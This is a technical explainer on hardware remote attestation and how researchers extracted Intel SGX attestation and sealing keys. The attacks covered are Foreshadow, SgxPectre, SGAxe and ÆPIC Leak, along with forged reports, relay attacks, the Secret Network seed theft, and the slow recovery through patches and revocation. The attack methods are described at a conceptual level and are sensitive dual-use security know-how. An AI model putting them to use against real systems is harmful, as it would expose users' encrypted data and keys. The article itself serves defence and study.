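# Compromised hardware roots of trust and extracted attestation keys

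## What does remote attestation prove, and what does it rest on?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what software it has loaded. The computer produces an attestation report, a short statement of what it has loaded, and digitally signs it with a private key called the attestation key. This key is kept in the computer's hardware, where neither the machine's owner nor its operating system should be able to read it. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. The party that checks the report and decides whether to accept it is called the verifier. Documents from Intel, and those on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip fitted to many computers, call the report a quote.

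Remote attestation exists because people often run programs on computers that belong to someone else. When a cloud customer rents a virtual machine, the cloud company's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones, can ordinarily read and alter everything inside it. Processor makers responded with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner and operating system. Some TEEs, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), hold part of a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. Others hold a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The main examples are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP.

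A TEE is of little use to a remote customer who cannot tell whether it is there or what is running in it. Costan and Devadas point out in *Intel SGX Explained* that the computer's owner can still load any software. Attestation lets the customer detect the wrong program and refuse to send data to the machine running it. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes other uses. A bank's system can refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown state, and a manufacturer can release the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to devices that pass the check.

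### One attestation, step by step

The verifier starts by sending a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. A report containing that nonce must have been signed after the nonce was sent. Without a nonce, a machine could replay a genuine report that it signed last month, when it was still running the approved software.

The report also needs a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length, 384 bits in the function that TDX and SEV-SNP use. Changing one byte of the input changes the value, and there is no practical way to find two inputs that share one. Software arrives in pieces, so the hardware keeps a running value $R$ and folds in the hash $m$ of each piece as it comes. In TDX, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the rule for the registers that record software loaded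 after launch is

$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where the bars mean that the two values stand end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads late cannot erase the trace of what loaded before it. SEV-SNP applies the same idea to the first contents of a virtual machine's memory. For every page, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe, the new hash takes in the previous hash, the hash of the page's contents, the page's address, its type and its permissions. The same code at a different address, or in a different order, gives a different result.

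An ordinary computer measures its software in layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the read-only code itself. It belongs to the root of trust, which consists of the hardware, first code and secrets that the rest of the system relies on but does not check. The verifier has only the manufacturer's assurance that these work correctly.

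The measurements in an attestation report are usually taken well before the verifier's challenge arrives. Birkholz and colleagues warn that these values may be much older than the signature over them. The nonce shows that the signature was made after the challenge, but the measurement may describe a launch that took place weeks earlier.

Next, software inside the TEE requests a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of data in both TDX and SEV-SNP, usually the nonce or a hash of the nonce and other data. The hardware combines this data with the measurement and the version numbers of the vendor's firmware, and the result is signed with the attestation key.

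The verifier now has a signature and must decide whether the key that made it belongs to a real chip. It does this using certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given owner or device. The verifier already trusts one public key, the vendor's root key. The root key has signed a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key has signed one for a key in the chip, and so on down to the attestation key. The verifier checks every signature in this chain, consults the vendor's list of revoked certificates, and rejects firmware versions with known flaws. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of AMD's root certificate rather than download it each time, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.

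Finally, the verifier checks for its nonce and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved software should produce. Someone must compute that value in advance, which is hard because the build must be reproducible byte for byte. Even a timestamp inside one compiled file is enough to prevent a match.

One gap remains. Suppose the operator has two machines, one running altered software and one running the approved software. The altered machine receives the challenge, forwards it to the honest one, and returns the honest machine's report as its own. The signature is real and the nonce is correct. This is a relay attack, and the usual remedy is to tie the report to the conversation. Costan and Devadas show how with Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The verifier picks a secret number $A$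 and sends $g^A$, which also serves as the challenge. The attested software picks a secret $B$ and returns $g^B$ together with

$$\text{Sign}_{AK}(g^A,\; g^B,\; M)$$

where $AK$ is the attestation key and $M$ the measurement. Both sides can now compute the shared key $g^{AB}$. An operator who merely forwards messages sees $g^A$ and $g^B$ but cannot derive $g^{AB}$ from them, and so cannot read what the verifier sends next. The verifier has learned that it is talking to the measured software, though it has learned nothing about where that software is running.

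### Who holds the key

The designs differ most in where they keep the attestation key and in what does the measuring.

A TPM stores its keys internally, separate from the main processor. Birkholz and colleagues note that firmware and software on the main processor, not the TPM, do the measuring. The TPM receives the resulting hashes, stores them and later signs them. The original TPM design covered all the software running on a computer, which made the trusted computing base (TCB) very large. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

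SGX reduced the TCB to the processor and the code in one enclave. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues), Intel's own account of the mechanism, divides attestation into two stages. An enclave first gets a local report from the processor, containing the enclave's measurement and a message authentication code. This code works like a signature, except that the same secret key is used to make it and check it. Only the processor and the enclave to which the report is addressed can obtain that key, so nobody outside the chip can check a local report. The enclave therefore addresses the report to the quoting enclave, a special enclave that Intel writes and signs. The quoting enclave then checks the code, which shows that the other enclave is running on the same processor, and replaces it with a signature from the attestation key.

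The attestation key is held in the quoting enclave and protected by the same isolation that it is used to attest. An attack that can read any enclave's memory can therefore read the quoting enclave's too.

TDX inherits this arrangement. The TDX module, an Intel program that runs in a protected mode of the processor, records one measurement of a virtual machine's initial memory and keeps four more registers for measurements of what loads afterwards. The processor issues a local report, and a quoting enclave uses SGX to turn it into a signed one, so a customer's evidence depends on an enclave even if the customer never runs one.

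AMD's SEV-SNP instead uses the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, with its own firmware. The Secure Processor measures each virtual machine at launch, holds the keys and signs the reports. Software on the main cores cannot access its internal state. Its attestation key is derived from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture, combined with the firmware versions. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out a chain in which a root key for each product line certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the individual chip's key. AMD's server generates the chip's certificate on request. That certificate is valid for seven years, and the two above it are valid for 25.

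| Design | What the measurement covers | What does the measuring | Where the attestation key sits | What certifies the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Software the computer loads, from boot onwards | Firmware and software outside the TPM | In the TPM | The TPM maker's certificates |
| Intel SGX | One enclave | The processor | In the quoting enclave | Intel, through EPID or DCAP |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The TDX module, then software in the virtual machine | In a quoting enclave | Intel, through DCAP |
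| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine at launch | The AMD Secure Processor | In the AMD Secure Processor | AMD's root and intermediate keys |

### EPID and DCAP

The two names in Intel's rows refer to two generations of signature scheme. SGX began with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). An ordinary signature shows which key made it, so a computer that signed everything with one key could be tracked across every service it dealt with. EPID avoids this by using group signatures. *Introduction to the Intel® EPID Scheme* describes groups in which each member has its own private key and all members share one public key. A signature proves that some member of the group made it, without revealing which one. In a second, pseudonymous mode, a verifier can also recognise a platform it has checked before. Intel ran the service that checked these signatures.

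Anonymity makes a leaked attestation key more damaging. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, observe that a verifier cannot tell which key signed a report. Until Intel revokes it, one leaked key can therefore sign reports for any number of fake machines, which makes every report from a genuine machine a little less believable.

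Customers had a different complaint. In Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), the company reported that large enterprises and service providers wanted to run attestation themselves. Intel's *Orientation Guide* adds some reasons: parts of their networks could not reach the internet, and some were unwilling to leave decisions about trust to an outside party. Intel's answer was the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which use ordinary signatures and certificates. Intel (2025) describes the sequence:

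1. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key for itself.
2. It places a hash of the public half in a local report and passes this to a second Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave.
3. That enclave signs the local report with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which it alone on the machine can derive from secrets in the processor's fuses.
4. Intel publishes a certificate for the PCK.

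The verifier follows the chain from Intel's root key to the PCK certificate, then to the attestation key, and finally to the report. The PCK is specific to one processor or server and its current patch level, so attestation no longer provides the anonymity that EPID did. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a software vendor's documentation, explains that Intel also knows the secret underlying the PCK, each processor's root provisioning key, so that it can support attestation.

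With DCAP, a data centre can download the certificates, revocation lists and patch information once and then check reports without contacting Intel. It still depends on Intel, however, because Intel signs all of those files and they go out of date. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists the certificate scheme as the only one that SGX supports and describes the EPID service as discontinued.

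### What must hold before a signature justifies belief

A valid signature shows that somebody used a certain key. It supports a conclusion about the software on a particular machine only if five further conditions hold.

1. The attestation key is secret. Anyone with a copy can sign a report for software that never ran, on a machine with no protection whatever. Van Bulck's group did extract such a key from Intel's quoting enclave.
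2. The measurement is honest. Whatever computes the hash must hash the code that actually runs, and that code must have no way to interfere. With a TPM, this burden falls on firmware outside the chip.
3. The software stays isolated after the hardware has measured it. If the operator can rewrite the memory later, the report stays valid while the program it describes has gone. AMD's design, by the account of Asad and colleagues, assumes that whoever houses the machine will refrain from invasive physical attacks. In today's clouds that is usually the same company whose hypervisor the design treats as an enemy.
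4. The report comes from the machine the verifier is talking to. A nonce does not secure this; binding the report to the encrypted channel does, provided that the attested software keeps its own half of the channel secret.
5. The vendor certifies only real chips. An attacker who gets a key of their own certified, through a lapse at the factory or with the vendor's help, has no need to steal one.

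If any of these fails, checking the signature more carefully will not reveal it. A report forged with a stolen key passes the same tests as a genuine one. An attacker with a stolen key or a false certificate can report any measurement without a genuine machine, while one who defeats the measuring or the isolation normally still needs a real chip to sign the report.

### What a measurement leaves out

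Even when all five conditions hold, the verifier knows only which software was loaded, not whether it is safe. An approved image that contains a backdoor, or an ordinary bug that lets an attacker in through the network, will still match the reference hash. A match is evidence that the software is safe only if someone has examined the source code and confirmed that it compiles to the program with that hash. With closed-source software, the verifier can confirm which binary was loaded but must rely on the publisher's account of what it does.

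The measurement also omits data that arrives after launch. In a typical SEV-SNP launch, it covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel with its command line and initial files, and the processor's starting state. It leaves out file systems that the machine mounts from disk, code that it downloads, and everything that changes while it runs. SGX likewise finalizes an enclave's measurement before the enclave runs any code. If the machine reads an AI model's weights from disk after launch, they go unmeasured unless some program hashes them.

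Designers can extend measurement beyond launch. The four additional registers in TDX exist for this purpose, and a measured kernel can check each disk block against a hash fixed at launch. But every such extension relies on software loaded earlier to make the later measurements correctly, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can load anything without recording it. Requesting another report does not help much either, because the launch measurement never changes while the machine runs. A virtual machine compromised after launch will still return the same value, with a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

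## How did software attacks extract Intel SGX attestation keys?

An attacker who can read enclave memory can try to read the attestation key held in Intel's quoting enclave. Researchers extracted it at least three times between 2018 and 2020, using only software running on the target machine. Most of these attacks required control of the operating system, but Intel designed SGX to withstand an attacker with that control.

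### How a processor leaks data through its cache

Main memory is slow compared with a processor core, so the core keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. The fastest is the L1 data cache, which holds 32 kilobytes on most of the chips discussed here. A program that times its own reads can tell whether data came from a cache or from main memory, and can sometimes infer what another program has been doing. This is a side channel, a leak through a side effect of a computation, such as its speed or power use, rather than through its output.

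Processors also save time through speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value still on its way from memory, the processor predicts which way the branch will go and starts running the instructions there. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path. Many processors also run a few instructions past a forbidden read before they raise the error. Discarding these "transient" instructions restores the program's registers but does not undo their effect on the cache.

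An attacker can use this to extract a secret. The attacker first prepares an array of 256 slots and removes them all from the cache. A transient instruction then reads a secret byte, which is a number from 0 to 255, and a second transient instruction reads the slot with that number, which brings the slot into the cache. The processor discards both instructions. The attacker then times a read of every slot and learns the byte from the slot that reads much faster than the rest. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, can both extract data this way. Meltdown reads the operating system's memory from an ordinary program, while Spectre makes a victim program leak its own data.

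### Leaks that the enclave's developer could prevent

Intel initially held that SGX did not defend against side channels and that developers had to write enclaves that did not leak. This was defensible for the attacks known at the time, which showed which parts of memory an enclave accessed and revealed a secret only if those accesses depended on it. Developers could respond with constant-time code, which follows the same branches and accesses the same memory regardless of the secret. *SoK*, a survey of SGX attacks by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, still lists most leaks of this kind as the developer's to fix.

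For the quoting enclave, the developer is Intel. In *CacheQuote* (2018), Dall, De Micheli and colleagues found that Intel's code for EPID signatures leaked a little information each time it ran. Part of every EPID private key is a secret number $f$. For each signature the enclave picks a fresh random number $r$ and includes in the signature the value

$$s = r + c f \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a fixed 256-bit prime and $c$ is a hash that anyone holding the signature can see. While $r$ stays completely unknown, $s$ reveals nothing about $f$. But one loop in Intel's code ran fewer times when $r$ began with zeros. By interrupting the enclave every few instructions and checking the cache each time, the researchers could count the passes. A full-length $r$ took 51 passes. A count of 49 meant that the first seven bits were zeros, which happens about once in 128 signatures and tells the attacker that

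$$(s - cf) \bmod p < 2^{249}.$$

One such inequality narrows down $f$ only slightly, but a few dozen together determine it. With 38, the researchers recovered $f$ more than half the time. They needed about 8,000 signatures to collect enough inequalities, according to their conference slides.

The attack compromised signers' privacy but could not forge attestations, because signing also requires Intel's own signature on $f$, which the attack did not recover. Each EPID signature contains a random value $B$ and a second value $K = B^f$, so someone who knows $f$ can tell who signed by checking whether the two match. They would also need to decrypt the signatures, which in practice only Intel could do, because the quoting enclave encrypts them for the attestation provider.

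SgxPectre, an adaptation of Spectre, extracted the whole attestation key. A processor predicts where a branch will go from its record of earlier branches, and Intel's chips shared these records between enclaves and outside programs. An attacker could fill the record with misleading entries, so that the processor briefly jumped to the wrong place in the enclave's code. If the instructions there loaded a secret and then used it as part of an address, the attacker could work out the secret from traces left in the cache.

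The attack worked only if the enclave contained two suitable patterns of code. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *SGXPECTRE* (2019), wrote a tool that searches compiled enclaves for them. It found both in Intel's development kit and in two other popular ones, so nearly any enclave could have been vulnerable. On a Lenovo laptop, the team extracted the attestation key from the quoting enclave that Intel had built and signed, then used it to sign a valid report for an enclave that was not running on SGX. Intel responded with new microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a processor, and in the team's tests the attack failed on patched machines. Developers could also, in theory, remove the vulnerable patterns from their enclaves.

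### Foreshadow

Two groups independently discovered the Foreshadow attack. A team at KU Leuven notified Intel on 3 January 2018, and a team from the Technion, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and Australia's Data61 did so on 23 January, according to the researchers' website, *Foreshadow*. The groups published their work together that August in the paper *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018). They wanted to know whether an attacker could extract secrets from an enclave whose code had no weakness.

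Meltdown itself could not extract SGX attestation keys. It relies on a forbidden read that causes an error, and on transient instructions using the data before the processor raises that error. When an outside program reads enclave memory, SGX raises no error. The processor returns a dummy value with every bit set to 1, and transient instructions receive the same value.

Foreshadow exploits the order of the processor's checks. Before applying this rule, the processor consults the page tables, in which the operating system records where each 4-kilobyte page of memory is and who may use it. The processor substitutes the dummy value only if that first check succeeds. Foreshadow makes it fail by having the operating system mark the enclave's page as absent. The processor eventually raises an error, but first it takes the physical address from the failed page-table entry and looks it up in the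 L1 cache. Enclave data is encrypted in main memory but not in the cache, so if the data is cached, transient instructions receive the real value.

Van Bulck and colleagues describe three phases for each byte:

1. The attacker gets the enclave's data into the L1 cache.
2. The attacker makes the page inaccessible and reads from it. Before the error arrives, transient instructions receive the secret byte and load the matching slot of the 256-slot array.
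3. The attacker catches the error, times a read of every slot and identifies the byte.

An attacker can complete the first phase by running the enclave, which loads its own secrets into the L1 cache as it works. This version of the attack does not require administrator rights. An attacker who controls the operating system can read the enclave's memory without running it. SGX has limited protected memory, so it relies on the operating system to move encrypted pages out when space is short and bring them back later. When a page returns, the processor decrypts all of it into the L1 cache. The attacker can therefore move any page out and back in, then read it. Such an attacker can also pause a running enclave at any point and read its registers, because the processor saves them to enclave memory at every interruption.

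Foreshadow undercut Intel's position that enclave developers should prevent side-channel leaks by writing constant-time code, because such code cannot protect an enclave that leaks even when it isn't running. Intel's documentation had stated that no outside software could read enclave memory, whatever its privileges, which was false on the affected chips. Van Bulck and colleagues note that Intel's own enclaves leaked even though experts had written them and had made them erase sensitive data as soon as possible. The fault was in the processor, so only Intel could repair it. Intel's position still holds for leaks that come from an enclave's own code, such as the one in CacheQuote.

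While investigating the flaw, Intel found two related ones, which Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) describe in *Foreshadow-NG*. These might let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, and one virtual machine read another's.

### From a sealing key to a forged report

The attestation key has to survive a shutdown, so the quoting enclave encrypts it and stores it on disk. SGX documents call this encryption sealing. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret fixed in the chip and from the identity of the enclave or its developer, so other developers' enclaves and other machines cannot obtain it. However, the operating system can copy the file containing the encrypted attestation key.

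The sealing key must be in the quoting enclave's memory whenever the enclave uses it, and Foreshadow can read it there. The attacker can then decrypt the file without SGX hardware and obtain the attestation key. With that key, an ordinary program can take the quoting enclave's place and sign any measurement the attacker chooses. Van Bulck's group forged reports this way, and Intel's attestation service approved them, although the code they described as protected was running outside SGX, under the researchers' complete control.

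A forged report also defeats the usual remedy for relay attacks, the signed key exchange that Costan and Devadas describe. An attacker with the attestation key can pick a secret $X$ of their own and sign

$$\text{Sign}_{AK}(g^A,\; g^X,\; M)$$

where $M$ is the measurement of the approved software. Every check passes, and the verifier sets up an encrypted channel with the attacker. If the attacker opens a second channel to the real enclave, they can read and alter everything that passes between the two sides. Van Bulck and colleagues give the example of a user who sends the private key of a cryptocurrency account to a wallet running in an enclave. The user's software checks the report, finds it valid and hands the key to a thief.

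Chen and colleagues point out that the two root secrets from which the processor derives its other SGX keys never enter enclave memory. Attacks like these, which read memory, therefore cannot obtain them.

### Why anonymity made a leaked key worse

These teams stole EPID keys. An EPID signature shows only that some member of a group made it. Intel grouped machines by processor type and patch level, and Chen and colleagues report that a group contains millions of machines.

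In EPID's fully anonymous mode, a verifier cannot tell whether two reports came from the same machine. Every signature uses a new random $B$, so $B^f$ also changes, and a verifier without $f$ cannot link the values. Ten thousand valid reports could therefore come from ten thousand machines or from one thief with one key. Under DCAP, all the thief's reports would depend on the same machine's certificate, but only a verifier that keeps track of the machines it has seen would notice.

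Anonymity also makes the stolen key harder to revoke. If Intel obtains the key, it can publish $f$, and verifiers can test each new signature against it. If Intel has only a report it knows is forged, it can list that report, and later signers must prove that their keys did not sign it. Neither method works against a thief who keeps the key private and whose forgeries go unnoticed. Intel can then only distrust the whole group and issue new keys to its honest members.

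The theft is also hard to detect. Foreshadow leaves no trace in typical log files, and an attacker with administrator rights could alter the logs anyway. SGAxe, a paper on a later attack, reports no known malicious use of its work, but if an attack leaves no trace, the absence of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

### SGAxe and the limits of the first repairs

Intel fixed Foreshadow with microcode updates on existing chips and hardware changes in later ones. In 2019, researchers found that Intel processors also leaked data from several small internal buffers. One of these, the line fill buffer, holds data on its way into the L1 cache. Attackers could read data from it but could not choose which data they got. Intel's main fix for existing chips was to overwrite the buffers each time the processor switched from one program to another. The buffers could still leak, but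 they were supposed to contain nothing useful after being overwritten.

In *CacheOut* (2020), van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues found a way to refill the line fill buffer with a victim's data after it had been overwritten to prevent leaks. They discovered that data leaving the L1 cache sometimes passes through this buffer, by a path that Intel had not documented. The attacker waits until the overwriting has finished, then fills part of the L1 cache with other data. This pushes the victim's data into the buffer, where the attacker reads it. Earlier work had measured a leak of about 0.1 bytes per second despite the overwriting, and CacheOut raised that to as much as 2.85 kilobytes per second. The attacker can also choose what to steal by choosing which part of the cache to fill.

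Another of Intel's repairs was a set of updates that let the operating system switch off TSX, a processor feature that CacheOut used. This protects users from malicious programs, but it does not protect an SGX enclave from a malicious operating system, which can switch TSX on again. Intel had also stopped TSX from running on a core while an enclave was using that core. The researchers bypassed this restriction too, probably because the enclave's data stayed in the L1 cache after the enclave had finished.

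The researchers first tested a laptop with a Whiskey Lake processor, which had hardware defences against both Foreshadow and the 2019 attacks. They recovered 71% of a small image of the Mona Lisa from an enclave over five runs. They also targeted a sealing key, narrowing it to some 747,000 possibilities after about 90 seconds of reading. Trying these against the encrypted file took five seconds. But the attestation key inside the file was only a debugging key, and the researchers had compiled and signed that copy of the quoting enclave themselves. Intel would not give the laptop trusted status or real keys because of an unrelated flaw in its built-in graphics processor.

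SGAxe, a follow-up attack, extracted real attestation keys. The team moved to a desktop with a slightly older processor, on which they could use a separate graphics card. The machine had every available update, and Intel's attestation service rated it as trusted. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by The Hacker News (2020), the attack followed the same route as Foreshadow, reading the sealing key from Intel's production quoting enclave and then decrypting the stored attestation key. A verifier that followed Intel's advice and rejected every unpatched machine would still have accepted reports signed with this key. Intel was first notified in October 2019 and released new microcode in June 2020. It rated the underlying flaw 6.5 out of 10, a medium severity.

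The team then set up a Twitter bot that offered "Attestation as a Service". Anyone could tweet a report at the bot and get it back with a genuine signature, without owning an SGX machine, according to the team's website, *CacheOut*. The bot signed more than 100 reports in two hours, according to the team's slides, *CacheOut and SGAxe*. To prevent abuse, the team set the field that identifies an enclave's developer to a fixed value, so that nobody could use the bot to impersonate a real product. The key stayed trusted for a month after the paper came out, because machines needed new firmware before Intel could reject the old version. The TEE.fail team, which developed a later physical attack, ran a similar bot, and Intel responded by updating its revocation lists.

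The slides also describe how an attacker could use a stolen key against Signal, the messaging app. Signal let users back up data under a short PIN, often four digits long. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so Signal combined it with a random number held in an enclave, and the enclave limited how often anyone could guess. Several servers kept copies of this number and used attestation to check one another. An attacker with a stolen key and access to Signal's network could forge a report for a fake server, request a copy of the data and read it. The researchers described this attack but did not carry it out. It would require an insider, a court order or a break-in at Signal, which are also the threats the enclave was meant to stop.

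### ÆPIC Leak and Downfall

Intel's newer Ice Lake and Rocket Lake chips were immune to Foreshadow and CacheOut but vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak (2022), which needed neither speculative execution nor timing measurements. Reading certain undefined registers of the interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to the core, returned leftover data from a buffer between two levels of cache. An attacker who controlled the operating system could push enclave pages through that buffer by moving them out of protected memory and back, as in Foreshadow. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues reports that the flaw exposed the processor's registers and three quarters of every second 64-byte block of enclave memory, and lists it among the flaws that can yield sealing and attestation keys. Van Schaik and colleagues also used ÆPIC Leak in an attack on the Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on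 SGX.

Downfall (2023) leaked the contents of vector registers, which hold several values at once. It exploited an instruction that collects values scattered across memory and that, when run speculatively, could pass on data left behind by another program on the same core. Encryption keys pass through these registers because Intel's built-in encryption instructions commonly use them. The survey puts Downfall in the same category as ÆPIC Leak, but Downfall exposes only data in use. An attacker would therefore have to catch an attestation key while the quoting enclave was working with it, and could not read it from an idle enclave's memory. However, Downfall affected all eight processor generations in the survey, from Skylake in 2015 to Rocket Lake in 2021.

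| Published | Flaw | Access needed | What it yielded | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CacheQuote | Operating system, plus the attestation provider's decryption key | Part of the EPID key, enough to identify the signer but not to forge | A software flaw in the quoting enclave, which Intel could fix in code |
| 2018 | Foreshadow | An ordinary program, or the operating system for the full attack | Sealing and attestation keys | Microcode in 2018; later chips immune |
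| 2019 | SgxPectre | Operating system | Sealing and attestation keys | Microcode stopped it in the researchers' tests |
| 2020 | CacheOut and SGAxe | Operating system | Sealing and attestation keys from a fully updated machine | Microcode in June 2020 |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Operating system | Much of enclave memory, which can include sealing and attestation keys | Microcode in late 2022 |
| 2023 | Downfall | An ordinary program on the same core | Vector registers, including encryption keys in use | Microcode in 2023, except for Skylake, which Intel no longer supported |

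## Can trust be restored after an attestation key leaks?

A patch stops an attack from working again, but anyone who has already stolen an attestation key can go on signing with it. To restore trust, the vendor must also give honest machines new keys and get verifiers to stop accepting the old ones. Intel calls this process TCB recovery and designed SGX with it in mind. More than a year before anyone reported Foreshadow to Intel, the Intel engineer Anati (2016) argued in the slide deck *TEE* that a TEE should be upgradable and that its attestation reports should reflect the updates a machine has installed.

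### The steps of a recovery

Each updatable part of the TCB has a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a security flaw. The processor derives its keys partly from these numbers, so a machine has different keys after a patch. Anati explains that a patched machine can still compute its old sealing keys, which it needs to read its old files, but a machine running old microcode cannot compute the new ones.

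A chain of hashes has this property. Let $K_v$ be the key for version $v$, and let

$$K_{v-1} = H(K_v)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Anyone with $K_v$ can compute $K_{v-1}$, $K_{v-2}$ and so on, but cannot work upwards to $K_{v+1}$. An attacker who reads the keys of an unpatched machine therefore learns nothing about the keys it will have after the patch, as long as the root secret is safe.

A recovery has four steps:

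1. Intel writes microcode that closes the leak and raises its version number.
2. Computer makers add the microcode to an update for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and the owner installs it.
3. The machine restarts and derives new keys. Under EPID, it then registers a new attestation key with Intel. Under DCAP, Intel issues a certificate for its new provisioning certification key (PCK).
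4. Intel signs and publishes a new list of patch levels, in which the old level is out of date. Verifiers check reports against this list.

The second step is awkward because operating systems can also load microcode and usually get it to users faster, but under EPID the processor derives its keys before the operating system starts. Van Schaik and colleagues explain that microcode loaded later can stop an attack but cannot change the version number, so the machine still fails attestation as out of date.

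Even a fully patched machine may not get a clean attestation result. For some flaws, Intel returns "configuration needed" if the owner has left on hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one core. For others, including ÆPIC Leak, it returns "software hardening needed", which means the enclave's code also needs changes from its developer. Intel's data does not show whether the developer has made them, so the verifier has to find out some other way.

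### Revoking one key or retiring a patch level

Intel can revoke a single key if it knows which one has leaked. Under DCAP, it adds the machine's certificate to a revocation list. *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, a post by Mithril Security, which builds on SGX, notes that this needs no action from anyone else, because verifiers would reject the processor's reports automatically.

As under EPID, this fails against a thief who keeps the theft secret, because somebody must first discover it. ÆPIC Leak, like Foreshadow, may leave no trace in ordinary logs, according to its discoverers' website.

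Retiring a vulnerable patch level works even when nobody knows which keys were stolen, because every key issued at that level becomes out of date. Owners of uncompromised machines must also install an update to get new keys. Intel did this after Foreshadow. According to Anjuna, a security company, Intel invalidated the old EPID group, and its attestation service stopped approving the group's keys. Any verifier that accepted only up-to-date machines was then safe from every key stolen through Foreshadow.

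This requires a patch, because without one honest machines have no newer level to move to. Intel does not plan patches for some physical attacks, so the only option left is to revoke individual keys. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked what the buyer of a second-hand processor could do if someone had extracted its key months or years before the sale. The post had no reply by November 2025.

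### How long patches take to arrive

Van Schaik's group measured the delay in the second step by downloading every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searching the files for Intel's microcode. Of roughly 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 were the first to fix a particular SGX flaw on a particular product. The six flaws studied all broke attestation and became public between 2018 and 2020.

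The typical manufacturer took 52 days after the flaw became public to release fixes for half of its products. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. Some products had a fix before publication, while others did not get one for many months.

These figures probably understate the problem. They cover only products that eventually got a fix, and they measure the time until an update became available, not until anyone installed it. BIOS updates are usually manual, and a failed one can damage the motherboard, so many owners never install them. By comparison, Microsoft released Windows updates within a week for three of six SGX flaws and took 83 days at worst, but under EPID those updates could not restore a machine's status.

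### ÆPIC Leak, from report to recovery

Manufacturers were not the only cause of delay. Intel also decides when to start treating unpatched machines as out of date, and with ÆPIC Leak it planned to wait almost seven months after publication. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website of van Schaik's group, gives the dates from which these periods follow:

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
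| Private report to publication | 5 December 2021 to 9 August 2022 | 247 days |
| Publication to the first recovery | 9 August to 29 November 2022 | 112 days |
| Publication to recovery for popular servers and desktops | 9 August 2022 to January 2023 | 145 to 175 days |
| Publication to the recovery first planned | 9 August 2022 to 7 March 2023 | 210 days |

Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022), in *ÆPIC Leak*, reported extracting SGX attestation keys within a few seconds. Publication of the attack code extended the danger from people who had found the flaw independently to anyone with a suitable computer. Yet two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated vulnerable machines as trusted.

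Intel moved the date forward by 98 days only after van Schaik's group showed what the delay had made possible. The earlier date still did not cover some of the most popular machines.

Intel had reason to wait, because enforcing a patch before it works properly would shut out owners who have no safe way to comply. In the same year, it postponed enforcement of another set of patches from July 2022 to a target of no later than April 2023. Intel (2022) cited feedback from its partners and faults that affected some products.

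### The Secret Network

The delay mattered most to the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. Most blockchains let anyone read every transaction, but Secret Network users encrypt theirs, and only enclaves on the network's computers, or nodes, can decrypt them. By October 2022, the network's currency had a total market value of about $150 million.

Every enclave held the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which it derived the decryption keys. The seed had not changed since the network began. To join, a new node sent an attestation report, and if the report passed, the existing nodes encrypted the seed for the new node's enclave. That enclave then sealed the seed and stored it on disk.

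Van Schaik's group bought an HPE server with a Rocket Lake processor, which was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak but still had trusted status. They registered it as an ordinary node and received the seed. They didn't need to forge anything, because the server was running the approved enclave on a real Intel chip. They then used ÆPIC Leak to recover the sealing key. The leak exposed only some of the bytes they needed, but the cipher expands its key into a series of related values, so they could calculate the missing bytes from the others. They used the sealing key to decrypt the seed.

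Anyone with the seed could decrypt every private transaction since the start of the chain, but could not use it to steal funds directly. The researchers decrypted only their own transactions. They proved that they had the seed by signing a public message with a key derived from it, and later destroyed their copies of the main network's keys.

According to Secret Network (2022), Secret's developers learned of the attack on 3 October 2022. The next day they blocked all registrations by cancelling the access keys that new nodes needed for attestation. They did this 56 days after ÆPIC Leak became public and 56 days before Intel's recovery. On 2 November, an upgrade expelled the vulnerable machines and let other types of hardware join again.

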